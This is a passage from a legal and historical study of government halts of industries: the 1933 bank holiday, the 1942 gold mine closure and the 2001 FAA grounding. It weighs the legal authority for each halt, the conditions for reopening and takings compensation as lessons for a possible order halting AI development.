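*Proclamation 2039* (Roosevelt, 1933), issued at 1 a.m. on Monday, March 6, suspended all banking transactions through Thursday. Banks could not pay out deposits, make loans or send money abroad. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both. It also let the Treasury Secretary permit any bank to perform any of its usual functions, so officials could make exceptions from the start. They soon issued regulations to keep food moving.

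The part of the 1917 Act that Roosevelt quoted let a president prohibit dealings in foreign exchange and the export or hoarding of gold, silver and currency. That could justify a ban on withdrawals, since people were hoarding the cash they withdrew, but it was a poor basis for banning ordinary loans. The Act was also a wartime law, and the country was at peace. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers*, Congress recognised these limits on March 9, when it extended the power to any national emergency the president declared. Congress also approved everything he had already done under the Act.

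The House passed the bill in less than two hours and the Senate in less than seven, by 73 votes to 7 (Financial History, 2023). Many members had no chance to read it, according to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. Roosevelt signed it at 8:30 that evening and two hours later extended the bank closure indefinitely, this time citing the new Act.

Congress could move so fast partly because Treasury and Federal Reserve staff had prepared. Months earlier, Awalt had locked away a draft law for reorganising failed banks, which went into the Act in full. The banks had little reason to challenge the proclamation during the three days when its authority was weakest, because it protected them from withdrawals by depositors. An AI company would usually have no such reason to welcome a halt.

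### Deciding which banks could open

Closing the banks stopped the withdrawals, but people would have lined up again as soon as the doors opened unless they had a reason to think their money was safe. On March 4, before Roosevelt's proclamation, Awalt and the outgoing Treasury Secretary, Ogden Mills, began sorting the banks into three classes:

- Class A banks had enough cash and easily sold assets to meet every demand at once.
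- Class B banks needed some kind of support.
- Class C banks could open only after a reorganisation, if at all.

Officials could do this quickly because federal examiners already inspected most national banks twice a year. Early on March 8, Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief examiners for lists of banks by class and gave them until 6 p.m. A lawyer then spent the night sticking coloured pins into a map to see which parts of the country would have a working bank.

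Of 5,938 national banks, only about 2,600 could open without new legislation. Awalt told a Senate committee that the bill would raise the number to about 5,300, leaving roughly 600 shut for the time being. The Act did this by giving banks new sources of money. The Federal Reserve's regional banks could issue emergency currency and lend it against a much wider range of assets, and a government corporation could buy shares in banks that needed capital. A bank could now open without being able to pay every depositor from its own resources, as long as it was solvent, meaning that its assets were worth at least as much as its debts, and had something it could borrow against.

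Roosevelt's order of March 10, reprinted in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Banking Holiday of 1933* (1933), authorized the Treasury Secretary to let members of the Federal Reserve System reopen. Licensed banks in the twelve cities with a regional Reserve Bank opened on Monday, March 13. Those in cities with a clearing house, where local banks settled payments with one another, followed on Tuesday, and the rest could open from Wednesday. State authorities decided whether state banks outside the System could reopen, because federal officials knew too little about them.

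The Treasury also insisted that each Reserve Bank approve the reopening of the member banks in its district. The Federal Reserve Board objected because it did not want the Reserve Banks to bear that responsibility. But Awalt reasoned that if a Reserve Bank had approved a bank, it would have to keep lending to that bank if depositors panicked again.

The hardest case was the Bank of America in California, which owed depositors more than $600 million. An examiner had warned in 1932 that its management and the state of the economy could put it in jeopardy. A newer examination did not show it to be insolvent, and Awalt thought keeping it closed would be disastrous for the country west of Chicago. The head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank resisted reopening it for about eight hours by telephone and gave in at 2 a.m. Officials therefore considered the effects of keeping the bank closed as well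 as whether it was sound.

Roosevelt promised the public in a radio address that only sound banks would open. When he read out a draft, Awalt warned him that in the rush there might be some exceptions. Roosevelt cut him off and repeated the promise.

It turned out to be nearly true. The Federal Reserve Board counted 91 licensed banks, with deposits of about $84 million, that had closed again or come under restrictions by May 31. Only three were national banks, and 83 were outside the Federal Reserve System. The state banks had probably been weaker already, so the difference does not prove that federal examiners were better judges. By the end of March the public had brought back about two-thirds of the currency it had hoarded since the panic began. It is hard to say how much the examinations contributed to this recovery, because the Reserve Banks' readiness to lend also made every licensed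 member bank safer.

The licences lasted much longer than the emergency. In 1947, President Truman's *Amending Proclamations March 6 and March 9 1933 and Executive Order* formally ended the Treasury's role in licensing ordinary banking.

### Why the Board closed the gold mines

The gold mines had done nothing wrong, but gold had almost no military use. *Time* magazine called it "100% nonsense" to dig gold out of the hills in wartime and rebury it at Fort Knox. The military did need copper for ammunition, and copper mines were losing workers to the draft and to better-paid war industries. In the spring of 1942, workers in copper, lead and zinc mines earned an average of $37.28 a week, compared with $53.30 in shipbuilding, according to Judge Littleton in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956).

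The government first restricted the mines' supplies. It ranked buyers of scarce machinery by their importance to the war, and by March 1942 gold mines ranked so low that they had almost no chance of getting new equipment. But the mines could still use what they had. The largest, the Homestake mine in South Dakota, had its own coal mine, timberland, power plant and foundry, and Littleton found that its stockpiled supplies would have lasted for the entire closure. A ban on selling new chips to an AI company would have the same weakness, because the company could keep using the chips it already owned.

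The Board's Order L-208, issued on October 8, 1942, went further and restricted the use of equipment the mines already had. Mines had seven days to stop using it to break new ore, and 60 days to stop everything except the minimum work needed to keep the mine safe and its machinery in repair. The order exempted hard-rock mines that had produced no more than 1,200 tons of ore in 1941, as long as they kept to 100 tons a month, and made a similar exception for small operations that washed gold from gravel. Mines that also produced important amounts of metals such as copper could continue. The Board could inspect a company's records, and violators risked fines, prison and the loss of access to scarce materials.

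### A law about materials, used to move workers

The Board relied on a statute that let the president allocate scarce materials and facilities. The order's preamble therefore cited only a shortage of materials, but Littleton concluded that nobody involved in issuing the order believed that was the reason for it. His colleague Judge Laramore wrote in his dissent in *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* that the president had no authority to close a business directly.

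The Supreme Court was more generous to the government in 1958, when it rejected the mine owners' claim for payment. Justice Burton accepted that freeing miners was a dominating consideration, but not that it was the only one. He held that the Board could lawfully consider how its orders on materials would affect the supply of workers. A law meant to increase production can therefore support an order to stop, at least when the order is intended to free resources for other work. That reasoning would give much less support to an AI halt meant only to prevent harm.

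In both 1933 and 1942, officials stretched a law written for another purpose. Roosevelt got Congress to repair his authority within four days. The War Production Board never did the same for its gold mine order, and nobody sued over that order until 1950, five years after it ended. Both orders worked while they were in force, despite doubts about their legal basis.

### Where the miners went

Although the government could close gold mines, it had no power to make civilians work in copper mines. In August 1942 Wilbur Nelson, head of the Board's mining branch, warned that gold miners would leave for shipyards and aircraft factories, as copper miners had. On October 3 he reported that the gold companies had 3,270 workers, only 896 of them skilled underground workers. About 300 of those would have to stay to maintain the closed mines, so the order could free at most about 600 skilled workers.

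The Board went ahead because the Army insisted. The Army had agreed to release 4,000 soldiers to work in copper mines, and its supply chief said it would be inexcusable to let gold mining continue. The mining historian McKinney describes this as close to an ultimatum in *Order L-208* (2018).

The War Manpower Commission, another wartime agency, tried to direct former gold miners to copper and similar mines. It barred employers in the West from hiring them except through the federal employment service, which was to send them to those mines unless that would cause undue hardship. For Homestake's workers, the nearest of these mines were about 500 miles away. Of the 178 who went to the Anaconda copper mine in Montana, more than 100 left within a year. Another 51 went to a Colorado mine that produced molybdenum, a metal used to harden steel, and only six stayed a year.

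McKinney reports two official estimates of how many gold miners the government placed in mines producing strategic metals, 497 and 1,156. Perhaps no more than 100 stayed for a year. Many of the others probably found work more useful to the war than gold mining, such as logging or shipbuilding, so the order did some good. But in its own evaluation a year later, the Board concluded that the benefits were small compared with the economic distress. The order had not changed the copper mines' low pay and poor conditions. Similarly, an AI halt meant to move engineers into safety research could stop their current work without making them take the new jobs.

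### Why the test for reopening mattered

A closed bank could reopen by showing that it was solvent, but there was no comparable test for gold mines. Mine owners could appeal on grounds of hardship, and the Board granted some exemptions, but it had not said what would have to happen before the whole industry could resume.

Without such a condition, officials kept finding new reasons to leave the order in place. In May 1943 thirty senators asked the Board to withdraw it, and an internal review found that the mines had lost most of their best workers before the order took effect. Gustav Peck, a labour adviser who had doubted the need for the order, now argued against lifting it because miners who had moved to war work would be tempted to go home. Later, military planners worried that new gold production would suggest the country was less determined to win. The Board revoked the order on June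 30, 1945, almost two months after Germany surrendered.

The delay was expensive because an idle mine deteriorates. Upkeep at the Idaho Maryland mine in California cost $75,000 a month, yet swelling rock still crushed its timbers. When the Board let the mine resume limited production in 1943, it was too damaged to produce even the permitted amount. McKinney blames the mine's failure to make a profit after the war mainly on rising costs and a fixed gold price, but the closure had made recovery harder.

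A government halting AI would need to say what a developer must show before resuming work, and would need people able to check it. In 1933 examiners already had recent reports on thousands of banks, and where they had none, federal officials left the decision to the states. If officials began studying AI systems only after ordering a halt, the halt would have to last until they learned how to judge them. The Treasury's licences also helped make banks safer, because depositors who believed a bank was safe left their money in it, whereas licensing an AI model would not change how it behaved.

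## When the government must pay

In 1958 the Supreme Court rejected the gold mine owners' claim, which officials had estimated could cost the government $30 million to $60 million. A small coal company whose mine the government had seized in 1943 also sued, and it won $2,241.26. The gold mines had lost far more, but the government had never taken possession of them.

### Occupying property and restricting its use

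The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, but does not prevent the taking. The payment should leave the owner as well off financially as if the taking had not happened, according to *Campbell v. United States*, a case about land taken under a First World War statute.

Courts recognise two kinds of taking. In a physical taking, the government occupies or appropriates property, or makes the owner let someone else occupy it. The government must then pay, even if the occupation is temporary. For example, the Army owes the landlord money if it turns an apartment building into a barracks. In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but a rule restricts its use so severely that a court treats the rule like an appropriation. Few rules are that severe, so a city that limits a building's height usually owes the owner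 nothing.

### The coal mine that won $2,241.26

The federal government controlled the Pewee Coal Company's mine from May 1 to October 12, 1943, and the mine lost $36,128.96 in that time. The company sued for the whole loss, but the Court of Claims awarded only the part that the court attributed to the government's decision to follow a War Labor Board recommendation. The Board had recommended giving the miners more vacation pay and refunding charges such as lamp rentals.

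In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the government had taken the company's mine. Officials had required the American flag to fly over it, put up signs reading "United States Property", and made the managers agree to act as government agents. The government argued that there had been no taking, but it had argued the opposite in its 1947 contempt case against the miners' union. Justice Black wrote that the result followed almost automatically from the ruling in that case.

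The justices ruled five to four that the government owed Pewee money. Black and three others reasoned that whoever runs a business keeps its profits and bears its losses, so the government had to cover losses during its control, even if the company would have lost more on its own. But Pewee had not appealed for the rest of its $36,128.96, so the Court could approve only the smaller sum. Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote, but he thought the government should pay only for losses it had caused, because compensation depends on what the owner lost. The four dissenters would have paid nothing, since nobody had shown that the mine could have operated without the extra benefits. Reed's test is the safer guide for an owner today, because Black's broader rule did not have a majority.

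The award was also small because Pewee did not ask for the usual payment for a temporary seizure, or offer evidence of how much it would be. That payment is the value of using the business, roughly what a tenant would pay to rent it.

### A railroad that had lost nothing

An owner can also lose a claim if the seizure changed too little. The Marion & Rye Valley Railway, a short line, fell under Wilson's general proclamation of December 1917, but federal officials never ran it or gave it specific instructions. It carried the same traffic as before and kept its earnings. In June 1918 a government lawyer wrote to the company that it was "not clear" whether the line had ever been under federal control, and released it in case it had been.

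The company claimed $14,425.94, half a year's payment under the formula for the railroads' guaranteed return. Justice Louis Brandeis rejected the claim in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marion & Rye Valley Railway Company v. United States* (1926). The formula only set the most the president could offer in a contract, and the company had no contract. It therefore had to prove a loss, which it could not do.

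### Why the gold mines received nothing

The Court of Claims found that six of the gold mining companies had enough machinery and supplies to keep working if the War Production Board had not closed their mines. It held that these six were entitled to payment and dismissed the claims of three others that had not shown they could have continued.

In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award to the six companies. Justice Harold Burton's opinion noted that the government had only wanted the mines to stop work, and had not occupied them, used them or taken their equipment. Burton accepted that a regulation can reduce the value of property so much that it becomes a taking, but held that losing the most profitable use of property is not necessarily enough. He was especially reluctant to find a taking in wartime, because he considered a temporary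 loss of income insignificant compared with the lives that other people were losing without compensation.

Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He wrote that the government had got everything it wanted from the mines, namely "their complete immobilization" and the release of the miners. In his view, if the government had taken possession of the mines and left them idle, its duty to pay would hardly have been debatable. He did not think the owners' right to payment should depend on whether an official had planted a flag on the site.

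Harlan was right that the two methods would have had the same effect on the owners. But Burton's rule is easier to apply, because many ordinary regulations stop somebody from doing something profitable, and the government could not pay for them all. Harlan tried to answer this problem by stressing that the order had singled out a small group of companies and stopped a lawful business completely. An order against one named AI developer would fit that description well.

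But Harlan's reasoning might not help the developer. Distilleries and breweries had received no compensation under wartime prohibition, and he distinguished the gold mines from them partly because Congress could reasonably conclude that alcohol made soldiers and defence workers less efficient, whereas nobody had found gold mining harmful. An AI halt would presumably rest on a finding that the system was dangerous, which would make it look more like prohibition than the gold mine order.

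### How courts judge a restriction today

The main test for a regulatory taking comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court ruled for the city after considering three factors:

- how much the restriction cost the owner;
- how far it upset expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested;
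- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembled a physical invasion or a general programme for the public good.

The Court gave no formula for weighing them. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, surveyed more than 200 regulatory takings cases in state courts and found that owners almost always lost, according to the housing industry publication Multifamily Dive.

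*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) applied this approach to temporary bans. A planning agency had banned building on sensitive land near Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it studied the effects on the lake. The landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had temporarily lost all use of their land. The Court disagreed, because the ban covered only part of the much longer period for which they owned the land, and the land would recover its value when the ban ended. The Court treated the length of a ban as one of the circumstances to weigh, and suggested that bans of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

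An AI developer could argue that this reasoning suits land better than software. A building plot is still there after 32 months, but a model shut down for that long may be worth very little because competitors will have released better ones. This argument is weaker if the government stops the whole industry rather than one company, because competitors are then less likely to pull ahead.

### The eviction ban

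During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments closed many businesses and restricted others. Rulings on the closure orders were much like the one on the gold mines. In 2022, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim from a Mississippi tanning salon that its city had closed for seven weeks. Landlords had more success with a different argument.

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, barred landlords from evicting many tenants who had not paid their rent, though the tenants still owed it. The ban lasted almost a year, until the Supreme Court let a ruling against it take effect because the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers. Landlords then sought compensation. One landlord, Matthew Haines of Texas, told Fortune (2026) that the ban had cost him and his investors more than $1 million.

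The trial court dismissed the landlords' claim in 2022, ruling that an order the CDC had no power to issue could not be a taking. The Federal Circuit revived the claim by a 2–1 vote in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). Judge Prost held that the government may have to pay for an unlawful order if officials issued it in good faith, within the normal scope of their duties, and without defying an explicit prohibition or the clearly expressed wish of Congress. Congress had itself extended this ban for a month. Without such a rule, she reasoned, the government could occupy someone's property, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay because it should never have been there.

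Judge Dyk objected that only Congress can commit public money, so an official who exceeds a statute cannot create a debt for the Treasury. He thought the landlords should have asked a court to block the order instead of waiting almost a year and then suing for money. He also warned about the cost, because the Supreme Court had treated nearly $50 billion in rental aid as a reasonable indication of the order's economic effect.

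The disagreement matters for any AI halt based on a strained reading of a statute. Under Prost's rule, the government might still have to pay if officials misread their powers in good faith. If officials defied Congress, the company would probably have no right to payment, so it would have to rely on a court to block the order.

Prost also found that the landlords had described a physical taking. She relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court required payment for a California rule that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. If that was a taking, she could not see why making landlords house people who did not pay would be different. The government pointed to *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), in which mobile-home park owners lost a challenge to rent control because they had invited their tenants. Prost replied that those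 owners could still evict a tenant for not paying.

She acknowledged that a slower eviction process might have cost landlords just as much without being a physical taking. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar oddity in 2015, when it held that the government must pay for raisins it made growers hand over, even though banning their sale would not have been a physical taking.

### The landlords' case since 2024

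The full Federal Circuit voted seven to three in June 2025 not to rehear the case (Poist 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). Judge Chen agreed with the majority but called the dissent's reading of earlier cases reasonable, and wrote that only the Supreme Court could settle what "authorized" means, Bisnow reports. The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the case by its November 2025 deadline.

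By the end of August 2026 there were 2,633 claims, according to Multifamily Dive. Earlier complaints had asked for $26 billion, but one of the landlords' lawyers expects a settlement of about $1 billion. The two sides have also had to negotiate how long the ban effectively lasted, because courts were so backed up afterwards that some landlords waited months for a hearing. A halted AI company could similarly claim for the time it needed to restart its systems and win back customers.

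Other courts have been less sympathetic to landlords. A federal judge in Seattle dismissed a challenge to Washington state's eviction bans, reasoning that rules about landlords and tenants are generally not physical takings, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*. But the Federal Circuit's ruling would govern most large claims for payment over a federal AI order, because that court hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims.

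### A company earning $100 million a day

Suppose an AI developer takes in $100 million a day and spends $60 million, leaving a profit of $40 million. One of its models brings in $50 million of the daily revenue, and switching it off would save $10 million a day in computing costs. The government could take over the whole company for 30 days and keep the profit, or order the company to switch off that model for 30 days. In both cases the owners would lose $1.2 billion.

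The takeover would be a physical taking, and the owners could claim the value of using the company for 30 days. Lost profit is a natural starting point for estimating that value, so they might receive close to $1.2 billion, or less if a court thought a tenant would not pay the entire profit as rent. If officials announced a takeover but left the managers and the earnings alone, *Marion & Rye Valley* suggests the owners would receive nothing.

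Suppose instead that the developer was already losing $10 million a day and the government's instructions raised the loss to $12 million a day, or $360 million over the 30 days. Under Black's rule in *Pewee Coal*, the government would bear the full $360 million, while under Reed's it would pay only the $60 million its instructions added.

*Central Eureka* suggests that the government would owe the company nothing for ordering it to switch off the model. *Penn Central* and *Tahoe-Sierra* probably lead to the same result, because the company would lose about 8 percent of a year's profit, keep its other models, and be free to resume after a month. *Darby* would not help the company either, because the order would not force it to let anyone else use its property.

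Small changes to the order could change this result. If the company had to keep running the model for federal agencies without payment, or if soldiers occupied its data centre to keep the model off, the owners could argue that the halt had become a physical taking. Routine inspections would be safer for the government, because the Supreme Court said in *Cedar Point* that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. An order to surrender the model weights would raise the same problem as the requirement to hand over raisins, though a court would have to decide whether copying a file deprives its owner of property.

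The government can therefore save a great deal of money by ordering a halt without occupying the building. The owners would then have more reason to fight the order, since they could not expect payment later. Congress can still choose to pay, as it did when it gave aid to the airlines after September 11, 2001. It never did so for the gold mines. Members introduced compensation bills from 1945 onwards, but Congress passed only a 1952 law giving owners another year to sue.

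## Stopping all flights: September 11, 2001

The government halted flights much more suddenly than it had halted gold mining, and unlike the mine owners, the airlines won compensation from Congress within two weeks. On September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control system, stopped all civil aircraft from taking off and then told those already flying to land. Within about two and a half hours, only military and emergency flights remained in the air. Airlines began flying again two days later, but many private pilots waited much longer.

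### From regional stops to an empty sky

Hijackers took over four airliners that morning. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, outside Washington. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back. The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* reconstructs the FAA's first decisions, and Dwyre, in *Shutting Down the Sky*, a National Archives article, covers the later ones:

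- **8:46 a.m.** The first plane hits the World Trade Center.
- **9:03** The second plane hits. Boston's air traffic centre then stops departures from every airport in its area.
- **9:05** New York's centre declares "ATC zero", which means that no aircraft may take off, land or pass through its airspace.
- **9:25** The FAA's national Command Center orders a ground stop, which keeps civil aircraft across the country from taking off.
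- **9:37** The third plane hits the Pentagon.
- **Shortly after 9:42** The Command Center orders all aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.
- **11:06** The FAA issues Advisory 036, which suspends operations throughout the national airspace.
- **12:16 p.m.** No commercial or private flights remain in the air.

Accounts differ on the time of the order to land. A summary of an FAA report, kept by the UN refugee agency UNHCR, gives 9:40, while senior FAA officials later testified that it was 9:45. The earlier time seems unlikely, because the Command Center gave the order in response to the Pentagon crash, which it learned of from television at 9:42.

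Sources also disagree about when the sky was clear. The aviation news service AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001) reports that the last airliner over the continental states landed at 2:07 p.m., and a follow-up AIN article gives the FAA's official time as 2:16. A third time, 12:16 p.m., has better support because Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator that day, gave it under oath and it matches the National Archives' account. A few late arrivals might explain the 2:07 landing.

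The number of aircraft is also uncertain. The FAA first estimated 4,300 and later settled on 4,546, but its administrator, Jane Garvey, told Congress that there were 4,873 flying under instrument rules, not counting any others. Pilots on instrument rules file a flight plan and follow controllers' directions. Many small aircraft instead fly under visual rules, with the pilot navigating and avoiding other aircraft by sight, often without talking to a controller. Nobody could count all of those, so "about 4,500" is as precise as the evidence allows.

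### Who gave the orders

At 9:25 a manager at the Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted a nationwide ground stop. Executives began discussing it, and the Command Center ordered the stop without waiting for them. Ben Sliney, the center's national operations manager, was on his first day in the job. He also ordered planes already in the air to land.

Early reports credited his superiors with the ground stop. According to AIN, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta ordered it verbally, and Garvey passed the order on at 9:26 and signed a written version three minutes later. The law Congress passed to help the airlines also attributed the ground stop to the Secretary.

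The evidence suggests that Sliney gave the order to land. *8.1 FAA Awareness*, a 9/11 Commission staff account on the Rutgers Law Review's website, cites a transcript of the Command Center's telephone lines for the order. At the Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), Belger agreed that Sliney had the authority to act, and said that Transportation Department officials were reaching the same conclusion at the same time. Sliney said the idea of landing everything came from the supervisors and specialists around him. Mineta and Garvey probably endorsed decisions that the Command Center had already made or was about to make.

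Sliney could act quickly partly because ground stops were routine. Belger said FAA staff ordered smaller ones every day, and Sliney described the national stop as a natural extension of those already covering the East Coast.

The agency did much worse with a decision it rarely faced. At 9:49 the Command Center told headquarters that somebody would have to decide, probably within ten minutes, whether to ask for fighter jets to intercept United 93, the fourth hijacked plane. A headquarters employee replied that "everybody just left the room". The plane crashed at 10:03, and headquarters never asked the military for help with it. Officials responsible for halting AI systems would probably also act faster if they had practised on smaller cases.

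### The FAA's standing authority

Existing law gave the FAA the power to stop flights, whereas Roosevelt had to stretch an old law to close the banks. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 and later legislation allow the agency to control the use of the country's airspace by regulation or order to keep aircraft safe. Another provision lets it issue emergency orders immediately, without the usual notice. Its rules also require pilots to follow a controller's instructions unless they have an emergency of their own.

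These powers put the shutdown in the first of Justice Jackson's categories from the steel case, which covers actions Congress has authorized. The only serious doubt was who inside the agency could use these powers. Slade Gorton, a member of the Commission, suggested to Sliney that the two decisions had not been his to make. Sliney answered that he was responsible for the safe operation of the national airspace and believed he had the authority.

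### Did the government invoke SCATANA?

People often claim that the government grounded the aircraft under SCATANA (Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids), a Cold War plan for responding to a Soviet bomber attack. Under the plan, the military would order civil aircraft to land, take control of the airspace, and switch off the radio beacons that enemy crews might use to find their targets.

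The claim is partly true, but it does not explain the ground stop or the order to land. AIN reports that the FAA retrieved the plan from its archives only after the attacks, and that its officials had probably not known it existed. The Register's *Did US air emergency procedure aid suicide hijackers?* (2001) quotes the FAA confirming that the beacons had stayed on.

In 2004 General Ralph Eberhart, who commanded North American air defence, testified that he had put a "modified SCATANA" into effect. A member of the Commission put the time at around 11:00, more than an hour after Sliney's order to land. Eberhart had left the beacons on and the FAA in charge, because the military could not have kept 4,000 to 5,000 aircraft safely apart. He also said his authority under the plan was for external threats. The FAA therefore cleared the airspace under its own powers, and the modified plan then helped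 determine which flights could continue.

The United States had grounded civil aircraft before, but only for exercises. AIN describes three between 1960 and 1962, in which the air force tested its defences against mock bombers. The largest, in October 1961, lasted 12 hours and forced airlines to cancel 2,900 flights, but they had more than two months' notice. The FAA therefore came to describe the 2001 grounding as the first unplanned one.

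In November 1979, a false alarm nearly caused a similar shutdown of air traffic. Someone at the air defence command mistook a simulation on a computer tape for a real attack, and controllers in one region prepared to ground all civil aircraft. The military found the mistake within six minutes. A system that can halt an industry in minutes can also do so by mistake, though an unnecessary landing usually does little harm.

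### Why nearly every pilot obeyed

Airline pilots had strong legal and practical reasons to comply. They needed an FAA licence to work, and the agency could revoke it. Controllers were already talking to most of them by radio, so they could give the order directly. They could also see on radar whether an aircraft was descending. Airlines sent the instruction to their crews by data link as well.

Crews and controllers also knew how to land planes, because they did it on every flight. In most cases the first suitable airport was the planned destination, and Southwest Airlines had to divert only three planes. The hard part was the number of planes landing at once. Belger estimated that one landed roughly every two seconds. Airports ran out of parking space, and planes queued on the taxiways.

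Even a pilot who ignored the order would have run low on fuel and had to land within hours. The ground stop had kept new flights from taking off, so the number in the air could only fall, apart from flights arriving from overseas. Canada took in more than 100 of those, and others turned back.

The threat of force was probably not the main reason airline crews landed that morning. *The First 109 Minutes* (Jones 2011), an Air Force history, reports that only 14 fighters at seven bases were on alert to defend the continental United States. Four of them and a spare jet took off during the attacks, and none intercepted a hijacked plane. Most airline crews obeyed the order to land long before a fighter could have reached them. They had also just heard that hijackers were using planes as weapons, so few would have wanted to keep flying.

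The ban depended more on force over the following days. By the evening of September 12, fighter jets were patrolling over as many as 20 cities. That day, two of them escorted a small Cessna to the ground in West Virginia for violating the ban, and AIN mentions unconfirmed reports of at least a dozen similar cases. When limited flights resumed, some private operators gave false call signs to get around the restrictions.

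These violations came from the part of aviation that controllers could see least well. The country had about 460 airports with control towers and more than 15,000 without. Officials admitted that it would be hard to stop a pilot from taking off under visual rules at an airport with no tower. The order also did not stop the hijackers. United 93 was still flying towards Washington when Sliney told everyone to land, and its passengers kept it from getting there.

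An order to halt AI would have fewer of these advantages. American AI developers do not need a federal licence to train a model, and no official is in constant contact with them. A data centre, unlike an aircraft, does not run out of fuel after a few hours. But stopping a training run is technically easy, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. Stopping an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, could be messier. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous activities, points out that a halted agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has sent to other systems.

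### Reopening one category at a time

The FAA let flights resume in stages, beginning with those that were easiest to check. The main dates in September 2001 were:

| Date | Flights allowed |
|---|---|
| September 12 | Diverted flights could finish their journeys, and airlines could move empty planes and crews |
| September 13, from 11 a.m. | US airlines could resume passenger flights at airports that met new security requirements |
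| September 14 | Parcel carriers and crop dusters could fly, and from 4 p.m. so could many private aircraft under instrument rules |
| September 15 | Foreign aircraft could return |
| September 19 | Some private flights could resume under visual rules |
| September 22 | Some flight training and sightseeing could resume under visual rules |

Airports also needed approval to reopen. Each first had to evacuate and thoroughly search its terminals, according to the FAA's *Secretary Mineta Re-Opens Skies to General Aviation* (2001) and an accompanying notice. It also had to bring in more police and restrict access beyond the security checkpoints. AIN describes an 11-point certification that fewer than 100 airports had met on the morning of September 13 and at least 200 had met by mid-afternoon.

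FlightGlobal reported that the ban on foreign airlines lasted until they could show they met the new security standards. American carriers did not return to normal service as soon as they were allowed to fly. Northwest Airlines stopped flying again on the evening of September 13 after security scares. A week after the attacks, airlines were running about 60 percent of their usual flights.

Officials could also reverse a decision to reopen. Crop dusters resumed flying on September 14, but the FAA grounded them again two days later after reports that terrorists might use them to spread chemicals. They resumed on September 18, away from busy airports. The 1942 gold mine order had no comparable way to let part of an industry restart and then stop it again if the risk changed.

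Private pilots waited longest to fly again. Outside Alaska, they could fly only under instrument rules, if at all, until September 19, and even those flights had to stay at least 25 nautical miles from Kennedy Airport in New York and Reagan National Airport in Washington. When visual flights resumed, restrictions still kept many of them away from the 30 largest metropolitan areas. In *FAA Administrator Jane Garvey’s Remarks at AOPA 2001*, Garvey told private pilots that the agency could not turn their flying back on "like a light switch". It first had to show defence and security officials that it had dealt with the known threats.

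In October 2001 the NBAA (2001), which represents business aviation, complained that the restrictions had "wreaked havoc" on previously successful companies. The FAA later lifted the special limits in 27 of the 30 areas, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose members wanted news helicopters back in the air. The agency kept smaller restricted zones in Boston, New York and Washington. Reagan National reopened to airlines in October 2001 but did not readmit private planes until 2005. *GA Remembers 9/11*, from the pilots' association AOPA, says that private flying never fully regained the access it had before the attacks.

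The pressure to reopen came mainly from the airlines and their passengers, and it largely ended within days. Private pilots were a smaller group and harder for officials to monitor, so restrictions on them could last for years. Similarly, a government that halted AI might soon let large companies that could afford inspections resume work, while smaller developers waited.

### The airline rescue law

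The airlines were still in serious trouble after flights resumed. All of them announced plans to cut their schedules by at least a fifth. Continental said it would lay off 12,000 people and US Airways 11,000. Midway Airlines, which was already in bankruptcy, closed for good.

House members introduced a $15 billion rescue plan two days after the attacks. President George W. Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act on September 22. It had four main parts:

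- **Grants.** Airlines could receive up to $5 billion for their losses, of which $4.5 billion was for passenger carriers and $500 million for cargo carriers.
- **Loan guarantees.** A new federal board could guarantee up to $10 billion in loans to airlines.
- **Limits on liability.** People who sued an airline over the attacks could recover no more than its insurance covered.
- **A victims' fund.** The government would compensate people who were injured and the families of people who died, but in general they had to give up the right to sue the airlines.

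The grants covered losses that the ground stop caused directly and extra losses from the attacks until the end of the year. A passenger airline received the smaller of its actual losses and its share of the $4.5 billion. Its share depended on its capacity, which the law measured by multiplying seats by the miles they flew. For example, an airline with 10 percent of the industry's capacity could receive at most $450 million. If it had lost only $300 million, it would receive $300 million.

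The loan programme was much smaller in practice. The board guaranteed less than $2 billion and turned down United Airlines, one of the largest carriers. The victims' fund had no fixed budget and paid out about $7 billion.

Congress paid the airlines even though no court had ruled that the government owed them money. Much of the money was for the fall in demand after the attacks, which would have hurt the airlines even without a ground stop. A later case suggests that they might have struggled to win compensation in court. Air Pegasus ran a heliport in Washington that lost its business when the FAA kept restricting flights there. In 2005 the Federal Circuit rejected its claim for compensation because the company had no property right in the public airspace that its customers needed. An AI company would have a somewhat better argument, since it trains models on private computers, but the gold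 mine ruling would still count against it.

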